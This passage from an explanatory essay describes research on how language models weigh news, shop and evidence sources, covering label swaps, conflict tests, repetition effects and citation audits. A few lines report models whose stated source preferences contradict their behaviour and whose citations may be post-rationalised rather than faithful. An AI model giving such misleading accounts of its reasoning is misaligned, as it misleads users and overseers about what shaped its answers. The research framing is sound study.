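Larger models had stronger preferences than smaller ones, and the models largely agreed where their preferences were strong. In the smallest models, the spread for shops was sometimes exactly zero. A model that always took the first offer would produce this result, since every shop appeared first equally often, so a zero spread does not necessarily mean that the model compared the two offers and found them equal.

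The models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* far more often for health papers than for computer vision papers. The subject also mattered for shops. The models chose BestBuy, an electronics chain, 97% of the time when the product was electronic and 51% when it was food. The subject mattered less for news outlets, perhaps because most of them cover everything. The models did not always pick the specialist source. For papers on computational linguistics, they ranked the physics and mathematics journal *Symmetry* above a well-known workshop on machine translation.

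How the label is written matters too. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when the label gave its name, but only 53% when it gave its X handle, @apfactcheck, and 51% when it gave the address of its X account. The organisation's own web address did not cause such a drop. Models also often treated "established in" a given year differently from the equivalent number of years since founding. A test that labels texts "field report" may therefore be of little use to the relief network if its search software labels them with a file number or a volunteer's email address. The test should use the same labels the model will see in use.

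### Three articles about one event

Experiments with invented stories are easier to control, but real articles differ in much more than their source labels. Khan and colleagues therefore collected coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that sets articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets side by side. The model received all three articles about an event and chose which one it would publish based on journalistic standards. The researchers varied the order of the articles and ran the test under six conditions: without source names, with the true names, with the true names and an instruction not to be swayed by them, and with the names swapped between political leanings in three different ways.

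Outlet names had a large effect on most of the larger models. Without the names, these models already selected right-leaning articles less often, and showing the names strengthened this tendency. When right-leaning articles carried the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets, the models did select them. The smaller models chose much more evenly, consistent with their weak preferences in the invented stories.

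Someone who audited the model for political bias using only the true outlet names would conclude that it was biased against the content of right-leaning articles. Swapping the names shows that much of the skew depends on which outlet is named. To correct a bias against content, a community would need to train how the model judges content, whereas a bias against outlets would require training how it treats particular sources.

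The same question comes up when a search engine writes an answer and cites a few pages in support. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied political bias in such citations in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, and warn that specific outlets may disproportionately shape what users see. To use a swap here, the experimenter exchanges the source names on two articles that both support a sentence and records which one the model cites.

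A label can also change how a model interprets a text before it chooses one. *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) varied the outlet named on a news article and asked models for the article's political leaning. Their answers shifted towards the outlet's known leaning, and the size of the shift depended on the model's family and size. The names also subtly changed the sentiment of summaries. If a model summarised the same text in more doubtful language under a press label than under a field label, a relief coordinator who only checked which text the model picked would miss the difference.

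### Comparing real items that differ

In ordinary use, a model searches and picks from a list of unequal results rather than from two matched texts. Song and colleagues studied this with 12 models acting as agents, each of which issued its own searches and selected from the results. The 4,822 requests were for products (1,500), hotels (786) and scholarly papers (2,536). For each search, an agent saw up to ten results, each with a title, an excerpt and a web address. It could select any number of them but could not open the pages.

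An agent may select Walmart more often than eBay because Walmart's items suit the requests better. To control for this, Song and colleagues had a separate model check each item against the requirements in the request, such as "machine washable" or "under $50", without being told the item's source. They compared two items only if both met exactly the same requirements, not just the same number of them. The checking model agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

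An item's position in the list could also affect the agent's choice, so Song and colleagues rotated each list of results. A list of ten items gave ten runs, with every item appearing once in every position. They then compared items from different sources in the same position, such as the Walmart item in third place in one run and the eBay item in third place in another. In each comparison, the agent selected only the first item, only the second, or both or neither, which counted as a tie.

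### The Bradley–Terry model with ties

When every source meets every other equally often, as in the experiments of Khan and colleagues, the percentage of wins is a fair summary. In search results the opponents differ. A shop that mostly appears next to social media pages could win most of its comparisons and still lose to every other shop. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this. It gives each source i a rating β, and the probability that i wins against j depends on the difference between their ratings:

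P(i beats j) = exp(βᵢ) / (exp(βᵢ) + exp(βⱼ))

Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. Beating a highly rated source therefore raises a source's rating more than beating a poor one. To allow for ties, Song and colleagues used an extension by the statistician Roger Davidson, in which the three outcomes have these relative sizes:

- only i selected: exp(βᵢ)
- only j selected: exp(βⱼ)
- tie: ν · exp((βᵢ + βⱼ)/2)

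Dividing each by the sum of all three gives its probability. The number ν (the Greek letter nu) sets how common ties are. A computer searches for the ratings and the value of ν that make the observed results most probable, and then shifts the ratings so that the average source has a rating of zero. The preference score of a source is its probability of winning against that average source minus its probability of losing:

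preference score = (exp(β) − 1) / (exp(β) + 1 + ν · exp(β/2))

For example, with β = 0.5 and ν = 3, the source wins about 25% of comparisons, loses about 15%, and ties the rest, so its preference score is 0.10, or 10 percentage points.

Song and colleagues redrew the requests at random 10,000 times and refitted the ratings each time to judge whether a rating could be due to chance. They called a source preferred or dispreferred if its rating differed significantly from zero, and neutral otherwise. "Neutral" only means that the evidence was too weak to show a preference in either direction. The ratings also simplify the results, because each source gets a single number even if it does well against one rival and unexpectedly badly against another. Across pairs of sources, the observed results correlated with those implied by the ratings at between 0.54 and 0.76.

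### What the agents preferred

Every agent preferred some sources and avoided others in all three domains. For the four most common sources in each domain, 110 of the 144 agent-source pairs showed a significant preference for or against the source. The median score was +15 points for preferred sources and −18 for avoided ones. All 12 agents preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target, another general retailer. For hotels, ten preferred Booking.com and half avoided Expedia. In the Qwen and Llama families, the newer models had stronger preferences, so these preferences do not seem to weaken as models improve.

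Song and colleagues then looked at pairs in which only one item met a requirement. They measured how often the agent selected the worse item when it selected exactly one of the two.

| Source of the worse item | Source of the better item | Worse item wins (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Dispreferred | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Dispreferred | Preferred | 2% |

The labels may not account for the whole gap between 68% and 2%. The items were real, and those from a preferred source may have qualities that agents like but the list of requirements leaves out. For example, a hotel's Facebook page may mention the pool and the parking but still be a poor answer for someone who wants to book a room. Such differences would explain both why agents disprefer Facebook and why its items lose even when they meet one more requirement than the alternative. To measure the label's own effect,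 the researchers had to change only the label.

Song and colleagues replayed the same lists to 11 of the agents, first with the web addresses removed and the source names masked, then with the addresses restored, and finally with the names in the text restored too. Between the first condition and the last, the average score rose by 5.8 points for preferred sources and fell by 5.9 points for dispreferred ones. In nine of the 11 agents, restoring the addresses alone accounted for more than 80% of the widening between the two groups. Because the sources had been sorted by their scores in the original lists, some of the extreme scores would probably have shrunk in any repetition. That effect is unlikely to explain most of the change, which occurred between the masked lists and the lists with only the addresses restored, both of which were new runs.

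In the swap, each agent had to choose between two items that met the same requirements, one from a preferred source and one from a dispreferred source. The four runs followed the pattern described above. The effect is the share of choices for the item with the preferred label minus the share for the other item, so a 60 to 40 split is an effect of 20 points.

| Domain | Smallest effect | Median of 12 agents | Largest effect |
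|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 19.2 points (GPT-5.4-nano) | 40.0 points | 64.7 points (Llama-4-Maverick) |
| Hotels | 2.5 points (Llama-4-Scout) | 11.5 points | 24.1 points (GPT-5.4-nano) |
| Papers | 8.8 points (Qwen2.5-32B) | 13.8 points | 21.4 points (Llama-4-Maverick) |

All 36 effects point in the expected direction, and 33 are statistically significant. This is good evidence that changing the label alone can change the agent's choice. A single score for each model's sensitivity to source labels would be misleading, because GPT-5.4-nano was the least affected agent in shopping and the most affected in hotels. These effects are not comparable with the preference scores from the search experiment. Here the agent had to choose exactly one item from each pair, and every pair set a favoured source against a disfavoured one, which makes the differences larger.

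### Telling a model to ignore the source

The evidence so far suggests that an instruction may not be enough to remove an unwanted preference. In the AllSides experiment, Khan and colleagues told the models not to be swayed by preconceptions about news sources and to focus only on the article's quality. The choices hardly changed, and in some cases the preference for left-leaning and centrist articles increased.

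Song and colleagues tested two instructions on five models in the shopping task. Before any instruction, the models chose the item from the preferred shop between 68.8% and 96.4% of the time. Telling them that a shop's address had no relation to the product's price raised or lowered these rates by less than 1.5 percentage points. Telling them that the dispreferred shop was usually cheap lowered the rates by 7.4 to 22.5 points, but every model still chose the preferred shop's item more than half the time.

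A positive instruction also worked in a different task. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-Nano to choose between sellers on Amazon, it picked the cheapest 48.4% of the time, and 70% of the time when instructed to decide by price. Models seem to follow an instruction to look for something more readily than one to disregard what they already associate with a name. If that holds outside shopping, the relief network would do better to write "field staff count families in person every evening" in the prompt than "do not be impressed by famous newspapers". Running the swap with and without the added sentence would show whether it helped.

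### From swaps to the community's target

To compare a model's ranking with its own, the network runs label swaps for every pair of its sources, fits the ratings, orders the sources by rating and calculates Kendall's tau between the two rankings. Five sources make 10 pairs of labels, so 40 pairs of texts per pair of labels and four runs per pair of texts come to 1,600 runs on one subject, which takes little computing. The four runs on a pair of texts are not independent, so anyone calculating a confidence interval should resample the pairs of texts and keep each pair's runs together.

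If the target consists of weights, the share of wins is a poor measure, because the quality of the texts interferes with it. Suppose the model picks text A with a probability of 0.90 when A has the field label and B the press label, and 0.60 after the exchange. Text A is evidently the better one. The exchange takes the advantage of the field label away from A and gives it to B, so it counts twice:

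weight difference = ½ × (log-odds of A with the field label − log-odds of A with the press label)

The log-odds are 2.20 and 0.41, so the weight difference is half their difference, or 0.90. The simple share gives a lower estimate. The model chooses the text with the field label in 90% of the runs before the exchange and 40% after it, an average of 65%, which corresponds to log-odds of only 0.62. The log-odds method is better when the model's software provides probabilities. It also detects a label's effect when one text is so much better that the model never changes its choice.

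A swap measures only the difference between two weights. Weights of 1.5 for a field report and 0.6 for a press article give the same result as weights of 3.0 and 2.1. In the additive model of evidence, two press articles would not outweigh the field report in the first case (1.2 against 1.5) but would in the second (4.2 against 3.0). A network that wants to know how many press articles it takes to outweigh a field report from its staff needs tests with several texts on one side.

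Testing conditional priorities requires a separate label swap for each subject. Suppose the network ranks field reports first on shelter numbers but has no preference on the weather. If the field label wins 82% of the time on shelter and 80% on the weather, the model has learned to favour field reports in general, which matches the first priority but not the second. A result of 82% and 51% would match both. The medical journal and electronics chain examples show that models can make distinctions of this kind, but not whether a model can learn one that a community invented.

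"No preference" is harder to confirm than a preference, because a small test can easily miss a real difference. In the results behind the table, the three effects that missed significance were all for hotels. One of them, for Gemini-3.7-Flash, was 13.3 points, which is larger than the significant effects of several other agents, but it was measured on just 15 pairs of items. The network should decide beforehand what range counts as no preference, for example 45% to 55%, and use enough pairs for the whole confidence interval to fit inside it.

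The untrained model should go through the same swaps to provide a baseline. Song and colleagues showed that training can produce a preference by training models to favour or avoid invented shops.

### When the label changes more than the name

A source label often carries accurate information about a text, so a model that uses it is not necessarily biased. In an example from Song and colleagues, a user wants a child's T-shirt for under $50, and neither search result mentions a price. The agent picks the Walmart item over the eBay one because of "typical Walmart pricing," using the label to make up for the missing price information.

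To test how much of the preference came from such gaps, the researchers added the same suitable price to both items. The preferred shop's share of choices fell in all five models, but by very different amounts. It dropped from 87.6% to 59.3% in Tulu-3-8B, but only from 96.4% to 93.6% in Qwen3.5-27B. Guesses about the price therefore explain most of Tulu-3-8B's preference and almost none of Qwen3.5-27B's, though Qwen3.5-27B may have been inferring other missing details, such as delivery or returns.

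For the relief network, the equivalent gap might be the date of the count or whether anyone visited the school. If both texts state that someone counted the families in person this morning, some members might still want the model to choose the field report, because they trust their colleagues to count carefully. Others might only want recent first-hand counts, and for them a journalist who counted in person is just as good. The swap can measure either version of the priority, but the network has to decide which one it means.

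Exchanging labels also creates combinations that would never occur. Song and colleagues' study includes an eBay listing for a rug. Their program removed the name eBay, but the text still reads like an eBay listing, with "New with tags", "1 available" and an item number. A model might reject it under Home Depot's address because the text doesn't fit a hardware chain. That reaction to the mismatch would then be mistaken for a reaction to the label. A fiercely partisan article under the name of a centrist outlet creates the same problem in the AllSides experiment. The network can reduce the problem by using texts that either source could have written, and by asking a few members to mark the pairings that seem wrong to them. If the effect disappears when those pairings are left out, it probably wasn't due to source weight.

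A model that saw a famous investigation many times in training may still connect it with the newspaper that published it, even when the prompt gives a different source. The swap would then underestimate source weight, because the true source would still influence the choice. This is one reason Khan and colleagues collected fresh articles from AllSides and published the software for collecting newer ones. Their paraphrases of recent preprints reduce the same risk for research papers. The network's unpublished reports avoid this problem if they were not in the training data, but the press articles they are compared with may not. A simple check is to remove the labels, ask the model to name the source of each text, and set aside the texts whose source it guesses correctly more often than chance.

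## Which source does the model follow when the evidence conflicts?

Different source weights only lead to different answers when the sources disagree, so cases of agreement inflate a model's score. Suppose the relief network ranks field reports above the press, and the two agree on 90 of the 100 questions it takes from its archive. A model that always follows the press scores 90%, although it gets all ten conflicts wrong. Only those ten questions show which source the model follows, and ten are too few, so the network has to construct more conflicts.

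In a conflict test, the model answers an ordinary question after reading two texts that support different answers, instead of picking the text it would rely on, as it does in a label swap.

### Building a set of conflicts

The two claims should be equally plausible. If one text gives the number of families in the school as 400 and the other as 40,000, the model will probably reject the larger number whichever source it is attributed to. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), models adopt a source's error more often when it matches an answer they already find likely. A test that pairs the correct figure with an arbitrary wrong one can therefore make a model look harder to mislead than it is. The texts should also contain the same amount of detail, because invented statistics can sway a model regardless of their source.

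To keep the models' training from affecting the result, Schuster and colleagues took 373 invented people, buildings, events and other entities from NeoQA and changed one detail of each at a time. They shifted numbers by up to 20% and exact dates by up to a year, and had a language model suggest alternatives for details such as professions. One of the researchers checked every alternative and removed implausible ones, such as a divorced child, which left 7,440 conflict pairs. Without any sources, the 13 models chose the altered detail between 48.7% and 53.6% of the time, so on average neither version had much of an advantage.

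The sources were also invented, because a real newspaper's politics and readership could affect the results. The government agencies had names like "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights", and the newspapers combined common American titles with invented towns. The private persons had common first and last names, and the social media users had handles such as @GrantedMortal7505. When asked, the models identified the type of source at least 98% of the time.

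The relief network instead wants to know about its own sources. It could write about invented schools in an invented district but keep the exact labels its search software attaches to field reports and press articles.

### The preference metric on one example

One of the prompts that Schuster and colleagues print contains two tables about a fictional small business owner, Sarah Kim. The tables are identical except that one gives her date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987. The model must answer with a single letter, A or B.

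These numbers are made up to show the calculation. Without source labels, the model assigns a probability of 0.57 to the letter for 1986 and 0.35 to the letter for 1987, with the rest going to other words. Rescaling the two to add up to 1 gives 0.57/0.92 = 0.62 for 1986. The experimenter then labels the 1986 table as coming from the civil registry and the 1987 table as coming from a social media user, and the probability of 1986 rises to 0.75.

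source preference = 0.75 − 0.62 = 0.13

With the tables in the opposite order, the probability might rise from 0.44 to 0.59, a preference of 0.15. The average over the two orders is 14 percentage points in favour of the registry. The model's preference for government agencies over social media users is the average over all 7,440 pairs, with new names drawn for each pair.

This metric, unlike a difference in log-odds, understates a label's effect when the model is already nearly certain, because a probability of 0.95 can rise by only 0.05. Many of the models strongly favoured either the first or the second table, and models with a stronger preference of this kind tended to have weaker source preferences (a correlation of −0.4). Schuster and colleagues conclude that their estimates are conservative.

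### The order the models followed

All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one marked "No source available". When both tables had a source, every model's preferences formed a consistent order, with no cycles such as preferring governments to newspapers, newspapers to people, and people to governments. The models also largely agreed with each other. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among several rankings from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), averaged 0.74.

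Schuster and colleagues combined the 13 models' rankings by the single transferable vote, a method used in some political elections, with each model counted as one voter. Government agencies came first and newspapers second, followed by private persons and social media users. The combined order stayed the same when the researchers reworded the instruction or replaced the letters with numbers. However, three of the 13 models changed their individual rankings after the rewording, so a community that tests a single model should use several phrasings.

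Differences within a type of source mostly had little effect. Most models slightly favoured local newspapers, people with academic titles, women and older people. Circulation and follower counts mattered more. To check whether models were simply drawn to larger numbers, the researchers presented similar numbers as article IDs, and the preference disappeared. The relief network could run the same check if its labels contain numbers, such as how many visits a field worker has made.

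These results come from English prompts and open-weight models with at most 72 billion parameters. The models had to answer immediately with one letter, and newer models that reason before answering may behave differently. The order is mainly an example of what a community might find before training, but the community still needs to measure its own model.

### What models profess and what they follow

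When Schuster and colleagues asked the models directly which source was more credible, the stated preference was the opposite of the one shown in behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons. These reversals tended to occur where a model had behaved differently from the others. Only Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B favoured young people over old people when sources conflicted, but both favoured old people when asked directly. Agreement among the models was higher on the direct questions (Kendall's W of 0.77) than in behaviour (0.59).

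If a community tries to find the model closest to its priorities by asking several models how they weigh sources, the models will probably seem more alike than they are in use, and the community may miss the differences it cares about. Asking is still an easy way to check whether a model recognises the names of the sources.

### When the model can decline to answer

A forced choice makes the model choose a source even when it has no good reason to prefer one. Schuster and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison of source types with a third option, "Can't be answered". Declining seems reasonable when two equally plausible tables have no sources, but nine of the 13 models gave that option an average probability of 20% or less. All three small and large OLMo-2 models gave it 1% or less.

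The other four models declined much more readily, but naming the sources had no consistent effect. The average probability of declining rose from 46.2% to 55.9% in Qwen2.5-14B and fell from 59.4% to 45.8% in Qwen2.5-32B. If these models had declined only because they lacked information about the sources, naming the sources should have made all four decline less. Eleven of the 13 models still ranked the four source types as they had in the forced choice, so the order does not depend on forcing an answer.

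A target needs to specify when the model should decline to choose a source. Suppose the relief network's members have a clear verdict on 80 of 100 conflicts and are evenly split on the other 20, where they want the model to say that the sources disagree. A model that always follows the field report could get all 80 right and all 20 wrong. A model whose mistakes are scattered across both groups could also score 80% overall. Scoring the two groups separately would show which kind of model the network has.

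### Repetition and independent confirmation

Many communities want a claim to count for more when a second person has checked it, but not when someone has merely repeated it. To separate the two effects, Schuster and colleagues set a government agency, the type of source the models preferred most, against social media users, the type they preferred least. They arranged the support for the social media claim in three ways and measured how far the models' preference shifted from a baseline of one agency against one user.

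| Support for the social media claim | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two different users, each with their own copy of the table | 33.90 points |
| Two different users named above a single table | 6.17 points |
| One user, with the table printed twice | 30.04 points |

All 13 models switched to the social media claim whenever the table appeared twice, but stayed with the government's claim when the table appeared once with two users named above it. The same two people support the same claim in the first two rows, yet printing the table a second time makes a difference of almost 28 points. When the table already appears twice, adding a second person makes a difference of only about four.

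A community that wants independent confirmation to count would want nearly the opposite pattern, with almost no change in the last row and similar, larger changes in the other two. It is partly reasonable for the models to give the second user little extra weight, since nothing in the prompt establishes that the two users obtained the date separately, and identical tables suggest that one copied the other. But this doesn't justify the large effect of printing one user's table twice. Schuster and colleagues compare that effect to the illusory truth effect, in which people tend to rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before.

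If the relief network's search results include three newspaper reprints of one agency dispatch, the reprints could together outweigh a field report, even though only one journalist visited the school. A label swap with one text on each side would not reveal this problem, because it would still show that the model prefers field reports.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports that most of the models in its experiments discounted exact repetitions much more than their response to a single message would predict. This can be consistent with the finding above, because a discounted copy can still have an effect. If the first copy of a dispatch adds 0.6 to the log-odds and the second adds 0.3, the second copy has half the weight but still moves the model further towards the claim. The two sets of experiments also differ in their set-up, so a community can't assume that its own model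 will resemble the models in either.

#### Telling the model about copies

Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess the credibility of the sources and added that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." The instruction weakened the effect of repetition in all four model families, but only the largest Llama model consistently returned to its original order. The researchers had more success with fine-tuning.

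Another option is to tell the model which reports share an origin. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), a study of how models judge duplicated news, Llama 3.2 and phi4 went by the number of reports and ignored a note that they came from one source. Gemini 2.5 Pro used such notes, but a wrong note led it to reject true news. For Llama 3.2 and Gemini Flash, a table listing where each report came from worked better than an instruction.

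*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) found that an instruction warning about shared sources can also reduce the influence of a text that is not a copy. It cites an earlier result in which statements about sources reduced the effect of distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds. For an answer near 50%, that is at most about three percentage points, but it could add up over many documents.

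The network could instead remove copies before the model reads them. This is easy when the copies are identical but much harder when someone has reworded them. The text-similarity detector in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* never detected articles that a language model had rewritten. On real articles, removing copies protected Llama 3.2 against copied falsehoods but also reduced the share of true claims it accepted by 10 points, because repetition had made it more likely to accept those too. A community that removes copies should therefore check whether its model still accepts well-supported claims.

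#### Testing for confirmation

*Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) contains a design that a community could adopt. Two records from different origins support the correct answer, while a single record, repeated a varying number of times, supports a competing answer. In one condition the model isn't told which records share an origin, and in another it is given the origins and a rule that each origin counts once. If all records have equal weight, a model that counts records will switch to the competing answer once the repeated record appears more than twice, while a model that counts origins will never switch. The number of copies at which the model changes its answer shows how vulnerable it is to repetition.

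The relief network could test confirmation with four versions of one conflict. A ministry bulletin always puts 250 families in the school, and the evidence for 400 varies:

- one volunteer reports counting 400
- the same volunteer's message appears twice
- a second volunteer forwards the first volunteer's count
- a second volunteer reports a separate count of 400

Suppose the model answers 400 with probabilities of 0.40, 0.68, 0.70 and 0.74 in these four versions. Repetition raises the probability by 28 points, from the first version to the second, while confirmation raises it by only four, from the forwarded message to the separate count. Those last two versions contain the same number of texts and names, so if the messages are about equally long and detailed, the difference comes from whether the second volunteer counted. The network might want something closer to 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.70.

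The network also has to define independence. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) gives an example of a written rule, based on how Islamic scholars examine the chain of people who passed on a saying of the Prophet. Its software upgrades a weakly supported claim, up to a limit, only if another chain of good enough quality confirms it. That chain must have different narrators, a different original source and, where language models passed on the claim, a different family of models. In eight checks where confirmation should not have counted, such as when two chains shared a source, the software gave no upgrade. In these checks, the software already had the chains. A language model reading ordinary articles would first have to work out where each one got its information, which the articles often don't mention.

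### Test sets based on real controversies

Invented conflicts isolate the effect of a source but don't resemble most of the questions people ask. Several test sets use real disputed claims instead. Someone has to decide the right answers for each set, and a community can use the set for its own priorities only if it can replace those judgements with its own.

In an early example, *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models*, Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues (2023) collected 20,871 claims from fact-checking articles, such as the claim that scribbling on Indian banknotes makes them invalid. They used the fact-checkers' verdicts as the right answers. All of the publishers had signed the International Fact-Checking Network's code of principles, and the network assesses them every year. For claims with a clear verdict, the researchers gave the model the date, the country and a yes-or-no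 question.

Of these clear verdicts, 12,515 were "false" and only 1,710 "true", so a model that always answered "no" would have been right 88% of the time. Bashlovkina and colleagues therefore averaged the accuracy on true claims with the accuracy on false ones. The smallest of three versions of Google's PaLM-2 scored 51%, close to guessing, and the largest scored 80%. The wording of the question also affected the answers. When the researchers asked the middle-sized version to explain why a claim was true, it accepted more than 80% of the false claims.

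The standard prompt contains no sources. A model may agree with the fact-checkers because it memorised their articles, because it saw the same evidence elsewhere, or because the claim sounds wrong. The score therefore measures agreement with trusted publishers' conclusions, but can't show that the model gave those publishers weight. Bashlovkina and colleagues add that the set of trusted sources should ideally come from a consensus of publishers rather than from one organisation's certification. The relief network could easily replace the publishers' judgement with its own by listing disputed claims about the district and recording its field staff's verdicts. This would be a useful check on what the model has absorbed from the field reports, but not on how it would treat a new report.

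Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, look at whether an answer acknowledges that its sources disagree. Their method breaks the answer into separate claims and has a language model judge whether each document supports a claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. One score is the share of such claims in the answer. The other is the average of this ratio over the claims:

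contradicting documents / (supporting + contradicting documents)

Lower scores are better on both measures. If a field report gives 400 families and a newspaper gives 250, the claim "400 families are sheltering there" has a ratio of 1/2. The sentence "The field report gives 400 and the newspaper 250" has a ratio of zero, because each document supports part of it and partial support counts. About half of the claims GPT-5.4-Mini and Qwen3-32B made on 100 contested questions were in conflict, and asking the models for balanced answers changed that share by less than two percentage points.

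ConflictScore does not specify which source should prevail. Liu and colleagues tested the method against the existing labels on 2,293 examples from five older datasets. Among 50 of the method's apparent errors, 28 turned out to be faults in the labels. The score suits a community that wants both sides reported, but it penalises the desired answer when the community wants the field report to prevail.

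The ratio could reflect the community's priorities if each document were counted by its weight. If the field report had a weight of 1.5 and the newspaper 0.6, the claim of 400 would have a ratio of 0.6/2.1 = 0.29, and the claim of 250 would have a ratio of 1.5/2.1 = 0.71. The score would then penalise an unqualified claim more when it contradicts a source the community ranks highly.

A third test set, CONFACT, includes named sources. Ge, Wu and colleagues created it for *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025). They searched Google for 3,180 fact-checked claims, most of them from Bashlovkina and colleagues' collection. GPT-4 judged whether each page supported or refuted the claim and found conflicting pages for 611 claims. Human annotators confirmed the conflict for 287 of them and rated each source's credibility.

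The right answer is again the fact-checkers' verdict, which is "no" for 486 of the 611 claims, so always answering "no" would be correct 79.5% of the time. Three models were 79.5% to 79.9% accurate when they took a majority vote among the retrieved passages, hardly better than always answering "no". Adding a description of each source from Media Bias/Fact Check made a modest difference. With the descriptions, Llama-3.1's accuracy when answering directly rose from 71.4% to 73.2%.

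The credibility ratings were also in dispute. Of the misleading sources that Media Bias/Fact Check flagged as unreliable, the annotators had rated 69.8% as trustworthy. Such disagreement is a problem for a test of accuracy, but a community could replace the ratings with its own ranking. It could keep the claims, pages and source names, and count an answer as right when it follows the highest-ranked source. It would have to drop claims on which its top sources disagree.

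The result could be quite different from the fact-checkers' verdict. One claim is that the footballer Paul Pogba quit the French national team over remarks by President Macron. Mehr News Agency, an Iranian outlet, reported that he had, while the BBC reported that Pogba called the story fake and planned to sue. A community that ranks Mehr above the BBC would have to mark the false claim as correct.

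CONFACT is the easiest of the three to adapt to source weighting, but a model that follows the right source in it hasn't necessarily used the source's name. The BBC article may be more convincing, or the model may have read the fact-check in training, since the searches date from September 2024. Swapping the source names on a sample of pages would help separate these explanations.

### The Authority Stack study

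A much larger study, *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (Lee, 2026), seems to offer a ready-made ranking of sources for eight models. It collected 366,120 responses about values, kinds of evidence and trust in sources. In the part on sources, the models chose between pairs drawn from ten types, including government regulators, academic publications, mainstream media and "direct stakeholders", meaning the people affected. Each model made 14,175 choices, because every pair appeared in seven professional fields, with three levels of severity, three deadlines and five repetitions.

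Lee writes that seven of the eight models ranked government first, but the results table shows six. DeepSeek V3.2 ranked international bodies slightly ahead, choosing them in 87.0% of their pairings compared with 85.4% for government. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked direct stakeholders first, at 85.2%, and government sixth, at 51.1%. All eight models ranked anonymous and crowdsourced material last.

These rankings are closer to professed trust than to source weight, and Schuster and colleagues' reversals show how far the two can differ. Each model received the names and descriptions of two source types, wrote its own dilemma about them and then chose a side, without reading conflicting texts from the two sources. Claude Haiku 4.5 may therefore have written stories in which the affected person obviously knew best, while another model wrote stories that favoured the regulator. Lee acknowledges that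 the models did not face identical situations and that a model might invent ones that justify its preference.

The evidence of consistency is also inconclusive. Lee reports that a model made the same choice in all five versions of a situation between 57.4% and 69.2% of the time, but gives this figure, and the results of repeat tests several weeks later, only for the questions about values. Lee also reports that at least three of the five choices agreed in 100% of cases, and presents this as evidence of stable preferences. But at least three of any five choices between two options must agree, so random choices would give the same result.

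Outsiders cannot easily repeat the study because the scenario texts and scoring algorithms are not public. Lee also founded and heads the organisation that runs the benchmark.

The preference for government is still credible, since Schuster and colleagues used a controlled design and found the same tendency in other models. The result for Claude Haiku 4.5 has no such support, and it would matter to the relief network, whose direct stakeholders are the families in the school. The network could test it by giving the model two matched counts, one from a family living in the school and one from the ministry, and then swapping the source labels.

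## Do a model's citations show which sources shaped its answer?

Label swaps and conflict tests need specially prepared texts, but a community can count citations in the model's ordinary answers, since every answer includes them. This count measures source weighting only if the cited texts influenced the answers.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. In the paper's example, someone asks for the capital of Germany, and the search returns one document that names Berlin as the capital and another that praises Berlin's nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the first document.

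That citation is correct, but it may not be faithful. A model that memorised the capital in training could have written "Berlin" without using either document, then cited the one that agreed. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. The answer looks the same either way, so a reader cannot detect it by checking the cited document. This matters a great deal to the relief network, which wants to know whether its field reports determine the answers, but hardly at all to someone who only wants to confirm that Berlin is the capital.

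### Counting citations against a community's list

A citation audit starts with a sample of answers from ordinary use. The auditor looks up each cited source's category in the community's target, such as Wikipedia's perennial sources list, and counts the citations in each category. The auditor then divides each count by the number of pages from that category that the search returned to the model.

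Suppose 100 of the relief model's answers contain 200 citations, and 140 of these (70%) are to field reports. The search retrieved 1,000 pages for these answers, each either a field report or a press article. Whether the 70% reflects a preference for citing field reports depends on how many of the retrieved pages were field reports.

| Field reports among the 1,000 pages | Field reports cited | Press articles cited |
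|---|---|---|
| 700 | 140 of 700 (20%) | 60 of 300 (20%) |
| 400 | 140 of 400 (35%) | 60 of 600 (10%) |
| 900 | 140 of 900 (16%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |

If 700 pages were field reports, the model cited one in five pages from each source, so the audit shows no preference. If 400 were field reports, it cited them at 3.5 times the rate of press articles. If 900 were, it cited press articles at a far higher rate than field reports, although most of its citations were still to field reports.

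Pooling different kinds of question can also make a model appear to prefer one type of source when it doesn't. Suppose a model answers 50 questions about shelter and 50 about the weather, with ten pages retrieved for each. Nine of the ten are field reports for shelter questions and one is for weather questions, and the rest are press articles. The model picks its citations at random, but cites four pages per answer on shelter and one on the weather. On average, it would cite 185 of the 500 field reports (37%) and 65 of the 500 press articles (13%). The auditor should therefore compare the sources within each question and then average the results.

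Even among pages retrieved for the same question, one may be more relevant or appear higher in the list. Matching pages on relevance and rotating their order, as Song and colleagues did with search results, would reduce these problems. An auditor who has only the finished answers can't do this, so the network should save the retrieved pages from the start.

### Audits of deployed systems

Several recent audits count the sources that public AI systems cite. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found that Perplexity, an AI search engine, cited the most credible sources, with an average credibility of 86% and only 0.7% non-credible. Across all the assistants in the study, about 130 cited sources on the war in Ukraine were disinformation, and roughly three quarters of those had ties to Russian propaganda outlets. The study attributes Perplexity's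 result to cautious retrieval. If that is right, the model that writes the answers may have contributed little to the result.

*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) examined ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on politics, health and the environment. All four concentrated their citations on a handful of websites, and about 16% of the cited sources were AI-generated. These figures describe the sources readers encounter, but they reflect both the search and the model, so they can't be read as the model's preferences.

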